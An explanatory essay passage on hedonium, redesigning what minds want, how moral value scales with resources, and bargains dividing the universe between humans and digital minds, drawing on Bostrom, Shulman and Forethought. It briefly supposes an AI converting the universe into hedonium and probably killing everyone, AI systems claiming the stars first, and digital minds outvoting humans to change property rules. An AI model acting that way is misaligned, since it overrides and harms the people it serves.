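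This is a good reason not to turn all available matter into whatever we now guess is best, because a permanent monoculture would end the experiments. It is a weaker reason not to compare futures at all. Popper's argument limits what we can predict, but we can judge that one imagined future is better than another without predicting either. Cosmos Institute itself accepts that some futures are much better than others. A reader of the essay doubted that MacAskill's theorising does any harm, or that not thinking about the question would be better. Refusing to compare futures also leaves the use of distant stars to whoever reaches them first, who may not have thought about how best to use them.

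Through experiments in living, free people might try many ways of life, argue about them, and mostly choose something close to hedonium. Cosmos Institute would then have little basis for objecting, since it thinks an answer gains legitimacy by holding up under that kind of testing. But hedonium itself would be a poor experiment, because a mind without memory or language couldn't compare its life with any other or tell anyone how it felt.

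### Changing what people want

So far, people's wants have stayed the same while the use of resources changed. A civilisation could instead create minds that want whatever takes few resources to supply, or alter existing minds until they do. In this invented example, each digital mind takes 20 watts to run, and the civilisation has a million watts:

| What the mind wants | Power to satisfy it | Total power per mind | Satisfied minds |
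|---|---|---|---|
| Travel through real landscapes | 980 W | 1,000 W | 1,000 |
| Travel through virtual landscapes | 5 W | 25 W | 40,000 |
| Something that is already true | 0 W | 20 W | 50,000 |

Switching to virtual landscapes multiplies the number of satisfied minds by 40. Eliminating the power those landscapes still use raises the number by only another quarter, because running the minds already takes most of the power. Changing what minds want can also remove the political obstacle to optimised bliss, since minds that want it won't refuse it.

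How much welfare this adds depends on the theory of welfare. On a preference-satisfaction theory that counts all these minds as equally well off, total welfare rises fiftyfold from the first row to the last. A hedonist would agree only if the minds in the last row feel as good as those in the first, and satisfying their preferences doesn't guarantee that. A pluralist who values contact with real places would think each mind in the second row had lost something, although the larger number of minds might make up for it.

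People may eventually be able to change their own wants. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom supposes that humanity has developed superintelligence safely and governs it well, that nobody needs human labour any more, and that human nature has become "entirely malleable". According to Chace's review of the book, Bostrom calls the ability to modify one's own mental states "autopotency". Machines might by then be better than people even at raising children, and people in despair at being useless could remove the despair.

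Rawlette argues that a hedonist should normally refuse to enter an experience machine, because people in contact with the world can help others and protect their own future happiness. This argument would be weaker in a world where other machines did both better, since a person who stayed outside would give up pleasure and gain much less in return.

According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom also considers purposes that might survive, such as honouring traditions, making the universe more interesting, and doing something that a friend needs you in particular to do. The reviewer objects that any humans who live to see such a world will change. If so, nobody today can be confident about what would satisfy them, and their descendants might accept the bliss that people now refuse.

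If someone redesigned people's wants to fit the available resources, critics say the new wants would resemble adaptive preferences, which people form because better options are out of reach. Aesop's fox, for example, decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sinhababu cites psychologists who argue that even subjugated groups come to believe their subjugation is justified. A government could satisfy more of its citizens' desires by keeping them poor and teaching them to want little, but that would hardly show that poverty was good for them. Making people content with bliss that takes few resources looks similar, especially if whoever alters them keeps the resources they no longer want.

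The comparison is strongest when someone alters existing people without their consent. Their later approval is no evidence that the change was good for them, because the change produced the approval. If Phoebe's neighbour had first altered her desires so that she asked for the machine, her request would not have excused him. The comparison is weaker for Bostrom's autopotent people, who choose the change themselves and have many other options.

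It is weaker still for a mind designed from scratch, since that mind never had other wants to give up. Ordinary wants also depend on accidents. People love their home towns, but would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. A want can therefore be worth satisfying even if the person had no say in acquiring it.

Preference-satisfaction theories have a different problem when designers can create minds from scratch and choose what they want. The designers could make almost any arrangement of matter, even a field of rubble, score perfectly by adding minds that want exactly that arrangement. Under these theories, the best wants to create would then be those that take the least energy to satisfy, however pointless they seem. One solution is to create only minds whose wants present people consider worth having. But this would give the people who refuse bliss today control over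 what future minds will want, a much greater power than deciding how to live their own lives.

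## Whether dividing resources could satisfy both sides

People who want hedonium and people who reject it may not have to settle who is right. The reachable universe is so large that the first group could turn nearly all of it into hedonium and still leave the second far more than humanity has today. Whether this split would nearly satisfy both groups depends on how much each still gains from extra resources once it has a great deal.

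### How the best achievable value grows with resources

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to assign values to futures. Extinction is worth 0, and a best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, is worth 1. If someone is indifferent between a particular future and a gamble with a 70% chance of a best feasible future and a 30% chance of extinction, that future is worth 0.7 to them. The paper calls a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9.

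Now suppose a civilisation makes the best possible use of its resources, $R$, by someone's standards. The value it achieves could grow with $R$ in four ways:

| Type of view | Example | Effect of doubling resources |
|---|---|---|
| Superlinear | $R^2$ | Value quadruples |
| Linear | $R$ | Value doubles |
| Sublinear, no limit | $\log R$ | Every doubling adds the same amount |
| Bounded | $R/(R+1)$ | Each doubling eventually adds less than the last, and value never reaches 1 |

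The total view is linear at large scales, and the Saturation View is bounded. In a note in Forethought's essay collection *better futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside superlinear views because their holders would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. They also set aside unbounded sublinear views. On those views, as on linear ones, a tiny chance of enormous value can outweigh a guaranteed excellent future. Unbounded sublinear views also make the value of what happens in one region depend on what exists elsewhere.

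This argument doesn't seem to work for logarithmic utility. In Hanson's dice gamble, a person with logarithmic utility would turn down a tiny chance of winning even $10^{140}$ times subsistence. Tiny chances would dominate only if the prize were far larger than physics seems to allow.

### Why most views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if, by its standards, the chance of a mostly-great future is very low, perhaps under 1%, assuming that humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call the opposite kind of view "easygoing". Their test case is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, with little animal suffering and no war. An easygoing view already counts this as a mostly-great future.

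Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Filling every galaxy with such a society would not be enough to get close to the best either, because they expect a few uses of resources to produce far more value per unit of resources than nearly all others. A universe full of free and happy people could still fall far short if another use of the same resources produced a thousand times as much value.

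They add that uncertainty about whether value is distributed this unevenly is enough to make the expected distribution uneven. That is true, but it doesn't make a mostly-great future unlikely. Suppose ordinary lives are equally likely to be 60% as efficient as the best use of resources or only a millionth as efficient. A civilisation that filled the universe with ordinary lives would then have a 50% chance of achieving a mostly-great future.

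Another reason for pessimism is that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48. This is a toy model, and in reality the factors may tend to be high together, which would make high-value futures more common.

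Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are fussy too. This is despite the limit on value, which, as with the Saturation View, stops a tiny chance of an enormously valuable outcome from outweighing a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

Suppose the value of the whole universe has an upper limit and equals $x/(x+1{,}000{,}000)$, where $x$ is total welfare. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can see and may contain a vast number of other civilisations, so suppose also that they already contribute 1,000,000 units. If humanity can add one unit with all its resources and half a unit with half of them, then using half adds almost exactly half as much value, because the curve is practically straight over such a short stretch. This view is therefore as hard to satisfy as a linear one.

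The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Awkwardly, someone could then prefer one gamble to another even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value. The limit must also be fairly low, or value will again be almost linear over the range humanity can reach.

Even with a low limit, much depends on how good and bad things combine. Let $v(x) = x/(1+x)$ for good things, and let equal amounts of bad things have equal negative value. One can apply the function to $g$ units of good and $b$ units of bad separately, or subtract first:

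$$V_{\text{separate}} = v(g) - v(b), \qquad V_{\text{joint}} = v(g-b) \quad \text{if } g \geq b.$$

Ten units of good with one of bad are worth 0.41 on the separate method and 0.90 on the joint method. Five units of good alone are worth 0.83 on both, so which outcome is better depends on the method.

The separate method makes tiny amounts of bad extremely important. Suppose common-sense utopia, around one star, is halfway to the upper limit, and an equal amount of bad is halfway to the lower one. A civilisation then fills all $10^{22}$ stars that humanity could reach and uses one of them for something terrible. The good can add at most 1, and the bad subtracts at least 0.5, so the future is not mostly great. With world wealth at \$400 trillion, this is like spending four millionths of a cent on bad things. (The note in *better futures* says less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which is too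 low.)

The joint method is easygoing, but it has odd results. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some larger number of happy galaxies, so that the total is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would then make the total mostly great. A view of this kind with no lower limit on value may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

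Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are rare among plausible ones. They argue well about linear views and the separate method, but a bargain depends on what people actually want, not on which views are plausible. Many people would refuse a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction if they could have a wonderful future for certain. By the essay's measure, they value that future at roughly 0.6 or more. These people would be easy to bargain with, even if they are mistaken.

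### Leaving humans a small share

Bostrom proposed an early version of such a bargain in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Haggstrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Suppose an AI works out that morality requires the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium, probably killing everyone. Bostrom suggested exempting a small preserve, say the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to maximise pleasure, while humans and animals would have one in which to build civilisations that could last for billions of years.

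Shulman and Bostrom later compared three policies for sharing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, the digital minds that get far more welfare from resources than humans do:

- all resources go to humans,
- all resources go to super-beneficiaries, or
- 99.99% go to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

By total utilitarian standards, giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests that from an ordinary human perspective this split may be "90+%" as desirable as giving humans everything, because 0.01% of such a future would still be astronomical wealth.

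A logarithm shows how this could happen. Let today's resources be 1 and the future's be $10^{30}$, and suppose each tenfold increase is equally valuable to the human side, with today's level counting as zero. A share of 0.01% is $10^{26}$, so the human side gets

$$\frac{\log_{10} 10^{26}}{\log_{10} 10^{30}} = \frac{26}{30} \approx 87\%$$

of its maximum. Hedonists with a linear view get 99.99% of theirs. To reach 90%, the human side would need 0.1% of the resources, or a future with $10^{40}$ times today's resources. A total of $10^{30}$ is not extravagant, since $10^{22}$ stars like the Sun would provide about $2 \times 10^{35}$ times the power humanity now uses.

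The result is sensitive to the shape of the human side's preferences. The bounded column below uses $R/(R+10^{13})$, which reaches half its limit at about the power output of half a star:

| Human share | Hedonists (linear) | Humans, square root | Humans, logarithm | Humans, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 32% | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 3% | 90% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 1% | 87% | Over 99.99% |
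| One part in 100 billion (Bostrom's preserve) | Over 99.99% | 0.0003% | 63% | Over 99.99% |

If value to humans grows with the square root of resources, the human side would lose nearly all the value it could have had. Even if value grows with the logarithm, the human side would lose over a third of the maximum under Bostrom's preserve. The bargain is easiest with people whom one good solar system or galaxy would almost fully satisfy.

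Dividing resources is most attractive before anyone knows who will control the future. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of taking everything, and the loser gets no more than humanity has today. Each side can then expect half its maximum, so both do better with a guaranteed 99.99% for hedonists and 87% for the human side. If the human side were 95% sure of winning, it would accept no less than 3.2% of the resources. Hedonists should still agree, because almost 97% for certain is much better for them than a 5% chance of everything.

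### Whether the fraction matters

Bostrom was inclined to prefer keeping the Milky Way as a preserve, even if morality favoured turning everything into hedonium, and called this consistent with placing great weight on morality. Haggstrom objects that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant. He argues that choosing the preserve might mean $10^{24}$ thriving beings instead of $10^{45}$ even happier ones, which would be far worse than any other immoral act in history. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because over 7 billion other people are alive. Yet he shares Bostrom's preference and admits he might be tempted by the argument that the preserve is only a small fraction of the whole.

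His objection is correct on the total view, where losing a galaxy of bliss is equally bad whether there are two galaxies or a hundred billion. But it applies only to someone who could choose hedonium everywhere and picks the preserve anyway. A hedonist who might otherwise get nothing should gladly give up one galaxy to secure the rest. Shulman and Bostrom offer the unequal split partly for this reason and partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

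The percentages are less helpful for that kind of hedging, because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who gave each theory's best feasible future the same weight would then have had to give a happy life on the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this absurd. They find other ways of comparing theories more plausible, and these give linear views more influence. So one side getting 87% and the other 99.99% doesn't show that the division is fair, or that someone unsure which side is right should choose it.

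### What the two sides could trade

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, examines whether people with different moral views could reach a similar division by trading. It compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of these coins with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, people who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way while total utilitarians took every other galaxy. People may also differ in how soon they want resources and how much they want to avoid risk, which would give them more opportunities to trade.

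Whether a small group could get that much by trading depends on what the majority wants. If the majority has logarithmic preferences, falling from nearly everything to 0.01% reduces its utility by 13% of the maximum, and a group that owns a millionth of the universe may have nothing to offer that would make up for the loss. If the majority cares only about the Milky Way, the small group can get distant galaxies in exchange for almost nothing.

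Will MacAskill thinks partial moral agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to get close to a eutopia. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future at under 1% of what it might be if humanity survives. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* helped raise his estimate to 5–10%. His estimate is still low because he expects several things to go wrong with trade.

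### People who object to hedonium anywhere

The worked example assumes that people on the human side care only about their own share. But some would object to hedonium even in a galaxy they will never see. If its existence lowered the value of the future for them by more than 87 percentage points, they would prefer to stay at today's level with no hedonium anywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems would be a catastrophe however ownership was arranged. People with those views might want most of the cosmos to remain a nature preserve, which total utilitarians would consider an enormous waste.

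In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one contributor contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures are recognisably human in their values, with the view that great futures must be radically different from humanity today. The contributor thinks there may be room for trade between the two. That seems likely if people with the first view see distant inhuman civilisations as having no value, but much less likely if they see them as bad.

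Objectors might refuse to sell. Forethought warns that if a majority makes the rules, it could ban things that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. MacAskill compares this to most rich countries criminalising MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are arguably the best goods money can buy from a hedonist's perspective.

One reply is to produce a "hybrid good" that both sides value, such as a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. This could satisfy people who dislike hedonium because it leaves so much out. But it would give hedonists much less of what they value. If stripping a mind down to its pleasure let the same matter produce 1,000 times as much pleasure, as in the earlier invented example, a universe of blissful whole minds would contain a thousandth of the pleasure in a universe of hedonium. Hedonists would do just as well with hedonium in 0.1% of the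 universe and nothing elsewhere.

### Two groups that both want everything

Suppose one group wants hedonium made of tiny minds, another wants it made of huge minds, and both have linear views. If they divide the universe equally, each gets 50% of its maximum, the same as it could expect from tossing a coin for all of it. Dividing it avoids a fight but otherwise benefits neither group. Making minds of an intermediate size would be better for both only if, by each group's standards, those minds were more than half as efficient as its preferred design. Forethought thinks such compromises are unlikely when each group wants something very particular.

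Groups whose values seem similar may have less to trade than groups whose values seem far apart. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably make a better deal with Claudia than with each other.

The human side might also become harder to satisfy as it gets richer. After meeting their other needs, people might want to collect galaxies, or might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. Wealth doesn't seem to make people much more altruistic. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about \$50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

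Even a very weak desire of this kind could ruin the bargain. Add a small linear term to the logarithm:

$$u(R) = \log_{10} R + \frac{R}{10^{28}}.$$

At today's level of resources, the second term is far too small to notice. At $10^{30}$, it adds 100 to the logarithm's 30, for a total of 130. A share of 0.01% gives only about 26, so the human side gets 20% of its maximum instead of 87%. The timing of a deal therefore matters, because people who bargain while they are still relatively poor may be satisfied with goods they soon have enough of, but might demand much more once they are rich.

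### Threats and bargaining power

Someone who wanted a larger share could threaten to make dolorium. This would especially endanger people who add up good and bad things separately, with a low limit on each total, because misery made from a single star's resources could cancel out half the value they hoped for. Forethought adds that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. If people could reliably prevent threats, Forethought thinks compromise could lead to a mostly-great future according to every kind of view it considers except linear ones.

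A group also needs some power before anyone has a reason to bargain with it. If one person in a million wanted hedonium, about 8,000 people alive today would want it, and they might own enough to trade with. But if a thousand people controlled everything, the chance that even one of them wanted it would be only about 0.1%. The human side could be just as powerless if AI systems or a few early settlers claimed the stars before anyone else could negotiate.

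Shulman and Bostrom think keeping a division stable is harder than describing one. Digital minds that copy themselves quickly could soon outvote humans and change the property rules. An equal basic income might fall below what a human needs to survive while still being enough for a digital mind. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help keep a division stable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and would design later generations to do the same.

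To judge whether such an arrangement would be fair to the digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether we would accept the same rules for humans in a similar position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit reproduction, and if people could copy themselves, each person might have to share one vote with all their copies. Similar limits on digital minds could therefore be acceptable, but denying a mind the vote merely because it runs on a computer would fail the test. Shulman and Bostrom think the case for protecting the human share would be stronger if the digital minds endorsed it. But their approval would be weak evidence of fairness if humans had designed them to give it.
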